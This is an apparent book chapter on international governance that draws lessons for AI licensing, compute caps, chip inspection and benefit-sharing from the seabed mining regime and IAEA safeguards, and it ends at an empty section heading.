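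An exploration contract lasts 15 years. The contract Nauru Ocean Resources signed in 2011, published as the International Seabed Authority's *ISA Contract for Exploration* (2011), lists the coordinates of four areas in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, a nodule-rich part of the Pacific between Mexico and Hawaii. It also includes a plan of work, a spending schedule, a training programme and standard clauses. According to the Authority's *Exploration Contracts*, contractors must train people from developing countries, file an annual report and, before starting work, submit a plan for responding to accidents. They must also collect baseline environmental data, and Pecoraro and Shah note that they need a full environmental impact assessment before testing mining equipment.

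Every five years the Secretary-General and the contractor review progress together. Contractors must hand back parts of their areas over time, so that nobody can hold a huge claim indefinitely. A German federal institute exploring for metal sulphides had given up 75 per cent of its original area by May 2026.

This supervision is slow and depends heavily on what contractors report. The International Seabed Authority's *Status of contracts for exploration and related matters* (2026) shows that two reviews of five-year periods ending in early 2023 were still unfinished in January 2026. The Commission's chair told the Council in July that most contractors were carrying out their plans satisfactorily, but that many had spent much less than projected. The contractors blamed the lack of rules for mining.

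### Reserved areas and the Enterprise

UNCLOS uses reserved areas to address Pardo's fear that the countries with the best machines would take everything. To explore for nodules, an applicant from a developed country must offer an area large enough for two mining operations, along with its survey data, and the ISA chooses which half to keep. Since the applicant doesn't know which half it will get, it has little reason to make one of them worse. Kallanish's *Blue Minerals Jamaica, ISA sign Pacific exploration contract* describes the result as a site bank, open only to developing countries and to the ISA's planned mining company, the Enterprise. Blue Minerals Jamaica's site consists of pieces contributed by a British company, the South Korean government and an intergovernmental consortium. Seven of the 19 current nodule contracts are for reserved areas.

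The Enterprise is supposed to explore, mine, process and sell minerals on behalf of humankind, and it has first refusal on the reserved areas. Three decades after the ISA opened, RIFS's *How to Govern the Deep Ocean?* (2026) still lists the Enterprise as "in development". It has an interim director-general, Eden Charles, but no mining operation. Charles has been studying joint ventures with existing companies. These ventures have to follow sound commercial principles, but Russia and India pointed out at the July 2026 session that nobody had defined those principles.

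Developing countries have therefore entered the reserved areas mostly by sponsoring companies, some of which have foreign owners. Nauru Ocean Resources and Tonga Offshore Mining, for example, are subsidiaries of the Canadian firm The Metals Company. Sponsorship gives these countries some income and a place in the industry, but much less control than Pardo had in mind. An international AI laboratory, the obvious counterpart to the Enterprise, would start at the same disadvantage, because the chips and expertise it needed would belong to the companies it was meant to counterbalance.

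### What a sponsoring state must do

A small state that sponsors a large foreign company could face a bill larger than its annual budget if the company damages the seabed and cannot pay. Nauru raised this problem at the ISA, and in 2010 the Council asked the Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) for an advisory opinion. The Chamber's eleven judges replied unanimously in *Responsibilities and Obligations of States with Respect to Activities in the Area* (2011).

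They held that the sponsoring state's main duty is due diligence. It must make its best possible efforts to ensure that the contractor complies, but it doesn't guarantee compliance. The state needs laws and officials who enforce them, as well as an agreement with the contractor. The standard of diligence can change as scientific knowledge improves, and it is higher for riskier activities. The state also has duties of its own, such as taking precautions where the science is uncertain and making sure that the contractor assesses environmental impacts.

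A sponsor is liable only if it fails in these duties and the failure leads to damage. If a state meets its duties but the company it sponsors carelessly causes damage and goes bankrupt, the state owes nothing and the damage may go uncompensated. The judges recognised this gap and suggested that the ISA consider a trust fund to cover it.

Poisel's *Deep Seabed Mining* highlights the judges' decision to hold rich and poor sponsors to the same standard. The judges worried that companies would otherwise seek out "sponsoring States of convenience", much as shipowners register vessels wherever the rules are lightest, though the decision seems harsh on a country like Nauru.

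A contractor's ownership can also change after a state has agreed to sponsor it. When Loke Marine Minerals, the parent of UK Seabed Resources, went bankrupt, another company took over its business, including two exploration contracts. The ISA asked what was happening, and the British government eventually confirmed that it would remain the sponsor. UNCLOS requires a contractor to have its sponsor's nationality or be under the effective control of the sponsor or its nationals. But the convention doesn't define effective control, and delegates are still debating whether it depends on who owns the company or who regulates it.

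### The missing rules for mining

The ISA adopted regulations for exploring nodules in 2000, for metal sulphides around hydrothermal vents in 2010 and for metal-rich crusts on undersea mountains in 2012. Of the 31 exploration contracts in force on 31 January 2026, 19 were for nodules, eight for sulphides and four for crusts. China sponsors five of them, more than any other country. (The ISA's website gives a total of 32, which includes a contract that a Brazilian company gave up in 2021.)

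Six of the contractors signed their contracts in 2001. They received extensions in 2016 and 2021, and the International Seabed Authority reported in May 2026 that the Council had approved another five years for each. When these extensions end, the six will have been exploring for 30 years. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Highlights and images for 14 July 2026* (2026) reports that the African Group told the Council extensions should not be automatic. Later that month the Council extended Nauru Ocean Resources' contract while an inquiry into the company's possible breaches was still open. Several delegations insisted that the extension implied nothing about the inquiry's outcome. Even so, it suggests that a licensing body finds it difficult to refuse a company that already holds a contract.

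The ISA's regulations for exploitation, its term for commercial mining, are still in draft. IISD's *ISA Council to Engage in Intersessional Work on Deep-Sea Mining Code* reported that the Council finished a second reading of all 107 draft regulations in July 2025 with much of the text still in brackets, which mark wording not yet agreed. A year later, delegates were working from a third revision and had still not agreed on protections against monopoly, the rights of nearby coastal states, or how to price damage to ecosystems that scientists barely understand. Talks will continue in 2027. Forty-six countries want a moratorium or a precautionary pause.

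Nauru tried to speed up the regulations in 2021 by invoking a clause in the 1994 agreement. The clause allows a state whose company intends to apply for a mining contract to demand that the Council finish the regulations within two years. If the Council misses the deadline, it must still "consider and provisionally approve" an application, and members disagree about whether this obliges them to approve it. The deadline passed in July 2023 without regulations. Nauru's company did not get permission to mine, and its Canadian parent later applied to the United States instead ("Bringing the leading AI powers into the treaty" covers mining under American law).

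Nemitz admired the Law of the Sea because states wrote binding rules before the industry arrived. The record supports him in one respect. Because UNCLOS required permission from the start, the long delay over the details has prevented mining under the convention, and countries that want better science first have lost nothing by waiting. Berman, Owley and Broad argue in *Using International Law to Protect Marine Biodiversity from Deep-Sea Mining* that the law requires countries to wait, because they read it as prohibiting mining unless science shows that companies can adequately protect marine life while mining.

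But some of the early rules proved unsuitable. The 1994 agreement had to drop the payment rates that UNCLOS had set for miners, and its two-year clause let a single state set a deadline that the 36-member Council could not meet.

An AI treaty signed before its detailed rules were ready would have to settle whether large training runs were allowed in the meantime. If they were, a state that disliked the proposed rules could drag out the talks. If they were prohibited, the treaty would amount to a moratorium, which some advocates would welcome but states with frontier developers would probably not sign.

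### A training run taken through the same steps

Suppose a treaty requires a licence for any training run above 10^27 operations, and a developer plans one of 4 × 10^27. The developer has 500,000 chips, each averaging 10^15 useful operations per second. Together they perform 5 × 10^20 operations per second, so the run will take 8 million seconds, or about 93 days. The developer has its headquarters in country A, which agrees to sponsor it, and the data centre is in country B.

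| Step | What the body would need to know |
|---|---|
| Sponsorship | Who controls the developer, where the chips are, and whether country A has the legal power to stop the run |
| Plan of work | The number and type of chips, the planned operations, the training data, the security of the weights, and the test results that would halt training |
| Technical review | How the developer's earlier models behaved, and whether the planned tests would detect dangerous abilities |
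| Council decision | Whether the reviewers think the plan meets the criteria, and what they could not determine |
| Contract | Which limits the developer accepts, and who pays if it causes harm |
| Reporting | Operations used so far, test results, security incidents, and who has access to the finished weights |

Sponsorship by country A alone would be hard to enforce, because country A can fine the developer but cannot send officials into a building in country B. UNCLOS addresses a similar case by requiring both states to sponsor a company that has the nationality of one but is controlled by the other or its nationals. An AI treaty could likewise require sponsorship from the state where the developer has its headquarters and the state where its chips are located. The sponsors would then have authority over both the developer and the building, but either state could block the licence by refusing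 to sponsor.

The plan of work is harder to adapt to AI, because a developer can describe its chips and data fairly precisely but cannot say for certain what the finished model will be able to do. A mining company doesn't know exactly what it will find either, which is why the ISA separates exploration from exploitation. An AI body could copy this by issuing one licence to train and test a model, and a second to release it once the results are in. This is probably the most useful idea in the seabed procedure. But exploration leaves nearly all the ore in place, whereas training creates the model, so someone could steal the weights, or the developer could use the model internally, before the body had ruled on the second licence.

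Approval could also take too long. Blue Minerals Jamaica waited about six months for the Council's approval, twice as long as this training run would take. Developers could give reviewers more time by applying while they were still building the data centre, but the reviewing body would still need full-time expert staff. The ISA's Commission reviews applications at scheduled meetings, and its members have asked for more administrative support even though they have no mines to supervise.

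The Council's voting rule would also need rethinking. If silence counted as approval, as it does at the ISA, a dangerous training run could go ahead because reviewers were overwhelmed or states were deadlocked. Counting silence as refusal would let governments stall a rival's developer without giving a reason. A treaty might set a short deadline and require written technical grounds for any refusal. It would still need a rule for missed deadlines, and for the riskiest runs it would be safer to make the developer wait.

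An annual report would come too late for a training run that lasts three months. The contract could require a report after each 25% of the planned operations, about every 23 days, and allow training to be paused if a test went badly. The contingency plan is easier to adapt to AI. Before starting, the developer would explain what it would do if someone stole the weights or the model behaved dangerously, and who had the authority to shut the model down.

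### Where the comparison breaks down

An ISA contract gives a company the exclusive right to explore a particular site, so nobody else can get a contract for the same nodules. An AI licence would only remove a prohibition that the treaty itself had created, and a rival could still train a similar model. States could make a licence more attractive by letting only licensed developers buy advanced chips or sell in their markets, but those benefits would depend on national laws.

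States would also give up more under an AI licensing treaty than they did under the ISA. When they accepted the ISA, they agreed not to claim an area that none of them governed. A state that joined an AI licensing treaty would let foreign governments forbid a domestic company to use its own property at home. For a country that sees AI as vital to its economy and defence, this is a far larger concession than forgoing some seabed minerals.

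A mining licence covers a site with fixed coordinates, although sediment plumes drift across the boundaries that a licence draws, as Mathlouthi (2026) points out in *The plume carries no flag*. An AI licence would cover a model, whose weights are easy to copy and send to another country, and which developers keep changing after its first training run. If the developer in the example later used 4 × 10^25 operations to improve the model's coding or biology skills, this would be one per cent of the original run and far below the threshold, but it might add the ability that had worried the reviewers.

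The threshold would also become outdated. Suppose better methods cut the computing power needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year. After two years, a developer could achieve with about 1.1 × 10^26 operations what used to take 10^27, and would not need a licence. So a treaty would have to count later training towards the original total, apply to copies and modified versions, and let the body lower the threshold as methods improved. Even those rules would be almost impossible to enforce once the developer had released the weights openly.

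States can agree by treaty to license activity within their own territory, just as they accept IAEA inspections there, so advocates have a good reply to the point about jurisdiction. International law doesn't prevent states from requiring a licence for large training runs and giving an international council the final decision.

They could also choose a weaker version, in which each government issues licences under common criteria and the international body checks that it applies them properly. This would be easier to accept, because any refusal would still come from the company's own government. It would also draw on the 2011 opinion, which explains what a state owes others when it sponsors a company. Sponsorship needs the least adaptation of any part of the seabed regime, since it works through national law even when the mining is thousands of kilometres away.

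Due diligence may be too weak a standard for AI, however. A sponsor that passes and enforces sensible laws has done its duty even if the contractor causes a disaster, and no trust fund could make up for a global catastrophe. The judges in 2011 worried that small states would lack the capacity to supervise large companies, but the main sponsors of frontier AI would include the United States and China, which have that capacity and a strong interest in seeing their own developers win. An international body that relied on their licences would need its own way to check how many chips were being used and for what purpose.

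## Inspection: what the atomic energy agency does and what AI would need

The IAEA has spent decades checking what governments tell it about their nuclear material, using an inspection system that it calls safeguards. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, list its core powers as inspecting facilities, verifying that states are not spreading nuclear weapons, and reporting violations to the UN Security Council. (The agency also promotes nuclear energy, and "Keeping the body independent of AI companies" discusses this double mandate.)

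### How safeguards work

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) requires every member without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all its nuclear material. Each state first declares the amount, form and location of its uranium and plutonium. It also gives the IAEA the design of each facility, so that inspectors know where someone could remove material unnoticed. Operators then record every movement of material, and the government reports the changes.

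Inspectors compare these books with their own measurements. They count and weigh containers, measure the radiation coming off them, and send samples to a laboratory. Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 200 kg and ships 300 kg, so it should have 400 kg left. If inspectors can find only 395 kg, the missing 5 kg is "material unaccounted for". Between visits, cameras record what happens in storage areas, and seals show whether anyone has opened a container.

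A small shortfall doesn't prove that anyone is building a bomb, because instruments are imprecise and some plutonium sticks to the inside of pipes. Inspectors therefore need a benchmark for how much missing material matters, which the IAEA calls a significant quantity. The agency defines it as the approximate amount of material for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded", according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*. The threshold is 8 kg for plutonium, 25 kg of the isotope uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium (at least 20 per cent uranium-235), and 75 kg of uranium-235 for less enriched uranium. A state would therefore need about 42 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent to reach a significant quantity, or almost 1.9 tonnes of reactor fuel enriched to 4 per cent.

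This method is less reliable at large plants. A plant that handled 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measured it to within 1 per cent would have a margin of error of 80 kg, ten times the significant quantity. Inspectors at such plants depend heavily on cameras and seals, because the accounts alone might not reveal a theft large enough for a bomb.

If the state cannot explain a discrepancy, the IAEA's Director General takes it to the Board of Governors, made up of 35 member states. The Board can call on the state to cooperate. If it finds that the state has broken its safeguards agreement, it reports the case to the Security Council, which can impose sanctions. "Settling disputes and enforcing decisions" discusses penalties.

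The IAEA's full safeguards system applies only to states without nuclear weapons. Nuclear Engineering International's *safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* explains that the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France have voluntary agreements, under which the IAEA applies safeguards at selected facilities. The leading AI developers are in the United States and China, so an AI agency would have to inspect most closely two of the countries where the IAEA has the least access.

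### Iraq, North Korea and the Additional Protocol

Iraq had a safeguards agreement, and in the 1980s inspectors regularly visited the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad and found all the declared material in place. Meanwhile, Iraqi scientists were secretly working on enriching uranium that Iraq had not declared, partly in buildings at Tuwaitha that the inspectors did not visit. The IAEA learned how far they had got only after the Gulf War of 1991, when the Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers.

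In response, the IAEA's Board approved a model Additional Protocol in 1997. A state that accepts it must declare activities from uranium mining to nuclear waste, including some research that uses no nuclear material and the manufacture of equipment such as centrifuges. Inspectors can visit more places, usually with 24 hours' notice and sometimes with only two hours'. They can also swab surfaces for microscopic traces of enriched uranium. The protocol helps inspectors find out whether a state has declared everything, while older safeguards mostly tested whether declared material was still there. But the protocol is voluntary, and Iran stopped applying it in 2021.

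North Korea provides better evidence that inspections can work. In 1992 it declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium from spent fuel on a single occasion. Inspectors took samples and measured the americium in them. Americium builds up in plutonium at a known rate, and separation removes it, so the amount shows when the separation took place. The samples indicated several separations, so North Korea had probably made more plutonium than it admitted.

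When North Korea refused to let the IAEA inspect two suspected waste sites, the agency's Board reported the country to the Security Council in April 1993. North Korea expelled the inspectors in 2002, left the NPT in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. The inspectors had caught its false declaration 14 years before the test, but other governments failed to stop the programme. *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* (Wasil, 2024) urges people who call for an AI version of the agency to consider the model's limitations. The agency's dependence on governments to act on what inspectors find is surely one of the most important.

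### Chesterman's agency

In *Weapons of Mass Disruption* (2021), Simon Chesterman, a law professor at the National University of Singapore, proposed an International Artificial Intelligence Agency based on the IAEA. Later, in spring 2023, three cofounders of OpenAI called for an "IAEA for superintelligence efforts", according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

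Chesterman starts from the bargain behind the nuclear agency, in which states without the bomb got access to civilian technology in return for renouncing nuclear weapons. His AI agency would spread the benefits of AI while enforcing a few red lines. The main one, on weaponised AI, could be read narrowly as a ban on lethal weapons that lack meaningful human control, or broadly as a ban on any AI system that posed a real risk of being uncontrollable or impossible to contain. States would also have to prevent the use of AI systems that nobody could trace to an owner, operator or manufacturer. Chesterman thinks a register of all AI systems would be unworkable because it might have to include every computer program, so he suggests that systems could carry a digital signature instead.

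The agency would also share information about rogue systems and help coordinate the response to emergencies. Chesterman doubts that a state would quickly admit losing control of an AI system. The Soviet Union was slow to admit the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, and states agreed to a treaty on reporting nuclear accidents only afterwards. If states have not accepted a similar reporting duty for AI before the first real emergency, he expects them to accept one after it.

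These are sensible jobs for an agency, but most give inspectors little to measure. An autonomous weapon may differ from a remotely piloted one only in its software, which a state could change after the inspectors left. Chesterman explains much better why states might want such an agency than how it would catch a state that cheated.

### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute is an American non-profit whose leaders argue that building superintelligence with anything like current methods would lead to human extinction. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, its researchers Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) draft a treaty that would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. Its inspections would focus on advanced chips, as nuclear inspections focus on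 fissile material, the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction. Chips are a reasonable substitute because they are physical, expensive and specialised, and training a frontier model takes thousands of them.

The draft bans any training run that uses more than 10^24 operations. For a run between 10^22 and 10^24, the developer must first submit its code and data, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve. Smaller runs need no permission. A separate limit of 10^23 operations applies to further training of existing models. The main cap is very strict, at a tenth of the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, used about four times that cap.

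The draft also limits where chips can be. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, must be in a declared facility. Each state has 120 days to find its clusters, move them into such facilities and give the treaty body a register of them. The state must then update the register at least every 90 days. It also needs approval to move AI chips, and a broken chip counts as a working one until the body has certified its destruction. These rules resemble nuclear accounting, but they track chips by serial number instead of material by the kilogram. Companies can keep their data centres, although the owners of small clusters might have to move them into larger buildings and use them remotely.

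The draft also lists ways to check what the chips are doing, since their location doesn't show this. Inspectors could install tamper-proof cameras, measure power, heat and network traffic, or rerun some of the declared work to see if the results match. Some of this would be familiar to the IAEA, which has more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals in place around the world, according to Scher and colleagues. If the body cannot establish that chips are staying within the rules, their operator must switch them off. This is a good rule because operators then gain nothing by making their data centres hard to inspect.

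A Coalition Technical Body would do the daily work under a Director-General. An Executive Council would sit above it, initially with only the United States and China as members, and either country could veto the technical body's decisions. In urgent cases, the Director-General could tighten the limits for 30 days without waiting for the council.

The council would also approve challenge inspections, which investigate suspected cheating. Because its decisions require consensus, either power appears able to block an inspection on its own territory. The draft partly compensates by encouraging both countries to keep watching each other with satellites and spies. This may be realistic, but it is far from an independent agency. The IAEA's Board, by contrast, decides by vote, and no single member can veto a finding against itself.

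### How AI differs from uranium

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, a 2025 review, covers 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Many of them describe how different the two technologies are, and these differences affect inspection in various ways.

| | Nuclear material | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Detectability | Gives off radiation and leaves traces that a laboratory can identify | Chips leave no such trace, though large data centres use a lot of power |
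| Civilian use | Mainly energy, medicine and research; the level of enrichment is a clue to its purpose | Almost every industry; the same model may have civilian and military uses |
| Copying | Impossible | Easy once someone has the weights |
| Number of holders | Mostly states and licensed operators, with over 700 declared facilities | Frontier developers are few, but chip owners and users of open weights are many |
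| Speed of change | Significant quantities have stayed the same for decades | The computation needed for a given ability has fallen about threefold a year |

Of the differences between nuclear material and AI, copying weakens the accounting method most. Stealing 8 kg of plutonium leaves a shortfall that inspectors may notice, but copying a model's weights leaves the original unchanged, so even a perfect inventory of chips would not reveal the theft. The problem is larger still for open weights. Scher and colleagues estimate that by mid-2025 there were between 50 and 100 models above their cap. They accept that nobody can stop people from using the openly released ones, so their proposal limits further training instead.

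Civilian use is also harder to separate from dangerous use in AI than in nuclear technology. Power reactors mostly run on uranium enriched to less than 5 per cent, while weapons designers prefer about 90 per cent, so an inspector who finds 60 per cent has a reason to ask questions. AI has no equivalent measurement. The closest is the amount of computation, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities from it.

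### Why a fixed threshold loosens

A compute threshold becomes outdated as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues use an estimate, based on past progress, that the number of operations needed to reach a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. If this continues, a training run of *C* operations *t* years from now will be equivalent to one of *C* × 3^*t* operations today.

After one year at this rate, a training run at Scher and colleagues' cap of 10^24 operations could produce a model that would have needed 3 × 10^24 at the start. After three years, a developer could legally build a model that would originally have needed 2.7 × 10^25 operations, 27 times the cap. To keep the permitted ability constant, the treaty body would by then have to cut the cap to about 3.7 × 10^22 operations and the largest unmonitored cluster from 16 chips to 0.6 of a chip. Inspectors would then be looking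 for individual computers, and Scher and colleagues say that monitoring ordinary people's machines would be wrong even if it were possible.

Treaty drafts show how a fixed limit on computation becomes less strict as algorithms improve. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposed a limit of 10^24 operations, which states would review every year because dangerous systems would need less computation over time. Two years later, Scher and colleagues proposed the same limit. If algorithmic efficiency tripled each year, a cap as strict as Miotti's would by then have been about 1.1 × 10^23. (The two drafts count operations slightly differently, but this doesn't change the point.) Progress can also be sudden. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, is estimated to have cut the necessary computation by a factor of 7.2 on its own, which equals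 about two years' progress.

Scher and colleagues want to ban research that would make training much more efficient or AI chips more powerful, though they admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea. To enforce the ban, inspectors would interview researchers, track where they worked, and be stationed inside some organisations. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

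The ban on research into new training methods is the least convincing part of the proposed inspection system. A new method can be a few pages of mathematics, and a researcher who works one out at home leaves nothing for an inspector to count or seal. But without the ban, the body would have to keep lowering its threshold until the clusters it needed to find were too small to detect. A treaty of this kind might gain several years, which could be very valuable, but it would be hard to maintain for decades.

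### Finding the chips and checking their use

AI software needs chips that very few companies can make, which gives supporters of inspection a good answer to the objection that AI is just software. Scher and colleagues report that Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips and that Taiwan's TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced processors in them. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits, and two or three firms dominate the supply of specialised memory. Inspectors at these factories could record each chip before it reached a customer. Taiwan's disputed status need not prevent this. Taiwan does not belong to the NPT, but it already admits IAEA inspectors under an arrangement with the agency and the United States.

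Factory inspections work best for chips that haven't been made yet. Customers worldwide already own earlier chips, which states would have to trace through sales records, customs data and informants. China is also developing its own supply chain. If export controls push more countries to do the same, factory inspections will become harder each year that states delay a treaty.

Another reply is that large data centres are hard to hide. Scher and colleagues think that a site with 100,000 H100s would be obvious from its size and power use, and that intelligence agencies could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and think those with fewer than 100 might be quite difficult to find.

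Whether this is good enough depends on the threshold. On the draft's assumptions, an H100 performs about 10^15 useful operations per second, so a hidden cluster of 1,000 could break the 10^24 cap in 12 days, and a cluster of 100 in about four months. But a run of 4 × 10^27 operations, like the example in "Licensing: how the International Seabed Authority grants permission", would take the 1,000 chips well over a century. Inspectors would therefore have a good chance of catching a secret frontier training run that used current methods, but a much poorer chance of enforcing a cap as low as the draft's.

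Visibility also has limits, as Iraq showed at Tuwaitha, where inspectors knew the site well but missed what was going on in other buildings. A satellite can show that a data centre is running, but not whether the chips are training a new model or using an old one to answer customers' questions, which engineers call inference.

There are technical ways to tell training and inference apart. Training with the methods of 2025 required chips to exchange data much faster than inference did, so inspectors could insist on slow network connections that allowed only inference. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* cites a study of the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles that similarly recommends making permitted and restricted AI systems easier to distinguish. But new training methods might need less data exchange. Inference could also become dangerous if models did AI research, and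 Scher and colleagues don't know how difficult it would be to monitor for that. They thought the models of August 2025 were probably too weak for this to matter much, but developers have released stronger ones since.

Military data centres would be even harder to inspect. The draft allows less physical access and more automated checks at sensitive sites, because armies and intelligence agencies do not want foreign inspectors near their computers. A government could also hide a forbidden project most easily at these sites.

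These methods need much more engineering before anyone could rely on them. Scher and colleagues say that research on AI verification is at an early stage and that current chips probably have security flaws that would let owners get around remote monitoring. They cite a 2024 estimate that it would take two to five years to develop ideal on-chip monitoring mechanisms, secure even against a skilled government cheating in secret. More than a year later, they knew of no significant progress. The version of *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that they presented at a conference in 2026 still relies at first on inspectors with continuous physical access to the chips, while engineers develop tamper-resistant mechanisms to reduce the need for inspectors.

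The review describes a more hopeful 2023 study of nuclear arms control by Mauricio Baker. Baker argued that AI verification could become about as manageable as the nuclear problems inspectors have already handled, provided that it focuses on hardware and that the methods and institutions are developed in advance. This seems right, but the second condition is hard to meet. AI inspectors would be trying to build their instruments while training methods changed every few months, whereas the IAEA had years to improve its own while the physics of plutonium stayed the same.

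### No Hiroshima for AI

Even a reliable inspection system needs states that want it. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* reports a common criticism of an "IAEA for AI", which is that countries broadly agreed nuclear weapons were a grave danger after the bombing of Hiroshima in 1945 but have no such agreement about AI. Chesterman (2025) makes the same point in *Silicon Sovereigns*. People were still living with the effects of the bombs when President Eisenhower proposed the idea that led to the IAEA in 1953, and Chesterman sees no "comparably visceral evidence" of what AI could do.

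The shock of Hiroshima made radical ideas respectable. The review describes a period from 1944 to 1951 in which governments seriously discussed handing atomic energy to an international organisation. But the resulting Baruch Plan failed, for reasons given in "Bringing the leading AI powers into the treaty", and the IAEA did not open until 1957. The NPT, which made safeguards on all of a state's nuclear material compulsory for most countries, came into force in 1970, 25 years after Hiroshima. A disaster might persuade states that AI is dangerous without persuading them to admit inspectors, at least for a long time.

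Some critics would drop the comparison altogether. Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, argue that it distorts the debate about regulation. A post on the international law site Völkerrechtsblog replies in effect that the IAEA can be a useful precedent for an institution even though AI is unlike nuclear technology. The review takes a similar view and adds that failed comparisons are also useful, because they show in advance which nuclear methods won't work. This is the better position for inspection, because declarations, inventories and seals transfer reasonably well to chips, but almost nothing the IAEA does would help to track a copied model.

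Chesterman has become much less hopeful about the agency he proposed in 2021. In 2025 he judged that states had "no appetite" for anything nearly as elaborate as the IAEA. He pointed to the Global Digital Compact, which UN members adopted in September 2024. Guterres had supported an AI watchdog in 2023, but the compact did not mention one and asked only for proposals for a UN office to coordinate existing work. Guterres called for independent oversight in November 2026, so the idea still has a powerful supporter, but states had not yet agreed to it.

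Chesterman worries that institutions that could have helped prevent the first true AI emergency may not be in place even by the second. States could shorten the delay without a signed agreement. The United States and China could each test monitoring equipment in a few of their own data centres, invite the other's engineers to try to defeat it, and learn which monitoring methods work before they have to depend on them.

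## Sharing the benefits with all countries

Testing monitoring equipment together would help the United States and China decide whether to trust an AI treaty. Most countries have no frontier developer and would gain much less from this testing. A treaty would still depend on them to register large clusters of chips and turn away developers looking for a country without rules. The drafters of UNCLOS also wanted support from countries that could not mine the seabed themselves, so they offered those countries a share of the proceeds.

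### What UNCLOS promised

Article 140 requires the ISA to share the financial and other economic benefits of mining in the Area equitably, with particular consideration for developing countries, but does not specify a method. *A Framework for the Common Heritage Fund*, a report by Cooper that the ISA commissioned, explains the order of payment. Mining royalties first cover the ISA's running costs. Part of the surplus then goes to developing countries whose own mines suffer from competition with seabed mining, and members can share the rest.

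The 1982 convention also set the charges for mining companies. A company could choose to pay 5 per cent of the value of its metals for ten years and 12 per cent after that, or a lower charge plus a share of its profits.

Developing countries wanted the technology as well as the money. The convention therefore made each contractor promise to supply its seabed technology to the Enterprise, the ISA's planned mining company, on fair commercial terms if the Enterprise could not buy an equivalent on the open market. Developing countries that applied for reserved areas could claim the same help. If another firm owned the technology, the contractor had to get that firm's written agreement to supply it or not use it. These duties would have lasted until ten years after the Enterprise began commercial production.

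The 1994 agreement cancelled the Law of the Sea convention's rules on mandatory technology transfer. Developing countries and the Enterprise, the mining arm of the International Seabed Authority (ISA), must now seek technology on the open market or through joint ventures. If they can't obtain it, the ISA may ask contractors and their sponsoring states to help, but only in ways that protect intellectual property. The agreement also dropped the convention's fixed charges on contractors and freed members from any obligation to finance the Enterprise's mines.

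The duty to share revenue remains, but the sharing rules depend on recommendations from the ISA's Finance Committee, which decides substantive questions by consensus. The five largest contributors to the budget are guaranteed seats on the committee until the ISA can fund itself, so any of them can hold up a formula it dislikes.

### Dividing money that nobody has earned

The ISA has no mining revenue to share, because no contract for commercial mining exists yet (Bombaka and Tippet, *Equity, Benefit-Sharing and Financial Architecture in the International Seabed Area*). Members currently pay most of its running costs, but the ISA's *Report of the Finance Committee* (2026) lists 49 member states that were at least two years in arrears, including six that had never paid anything.

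The committee has nevertheless worked on a sharing system since 2018. Negotiators are considering a royalty of 2.5 per cent, rising to 7.5 per cent after five years of production. Cooper cites researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who expect this kind of system to bring in about $90 million to $105 million a year from an average mine.

Suppose one mine pays $100 million. The ISA's approved budget for 2027 and 2028 is about $15 million a year, and would grow once there were mines to inspect. If the revenue covered that budget and a quarter of it went to countries with competing mines, a share Cooper mentions as an illustration, $60 million would remain. Split equally among 171 states, that is about $350,000 each.

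The committee is starting from a formula that gives more to countries with large populations and low incomes, rather than from an equal split. In Cooper's figures, doubling a country's population doubles its payment, and doubling its income per person halves the payment, within a minimum and maximum share. If the ISA had $250 million to distribute, India would reach the maximum and get $40.8 million a year. Bangladesh would get $11.3 million and Germany about $198,000. Fiji and Singapore would both get the minimum, $28,788, although Singapore's income per person is ten times Fiji's.

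Because most payments would be so small, the committee is also considering a Common Heritage Fund. In Cooper's design, the formula would set a spending limit for each country, which would then have to propose suitable projects, such as marine research. A second part of the fund would pay for regional training and research centres. Cooper argues that pooled grants could achieve more than small cash transfers. They could also benefit later generations, who cannot mine the same nodules again. But he acknowledges that direct payments would be simpler and cheaper, and that existing international funds have been criticised for paying slowly and for application procedures that the poorest countries struggle with.

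Bombaka and Tippet worry that research and training would become the main benefit because there would be too little cash. Even with six mines, they expect the average Pacific island state to get $46,000 a year at first and $468,000 a year from 2036, in 2018 dollars. Mining companies would keep at least 94 per cent of gross revenue, from which they would pay their costs. Greenpeace, which opposes seabed mining, commissioned their analysis. Cooper, working for the ISA, also concluded that direct payments would be too small to matter to most countries, so the finding doesn't depend on Greenpeace's view of mining.

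ISA members have not chosen between cash and a fund. In July 2026 the Assembly of the International Seabed Authority (2026) told the committee to keep working and to present the options to the Council at its next session. Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2026) reports that Jamaica, Costa Rica, Brazil and Argentina were among the states that wanted to keep alternatives to the fund open. Some of the money may never reach the ISA. The Metals Company has applied to mine under American law instead and expected a decision by mid-December, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026).

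### Article 82 and payments from national territory

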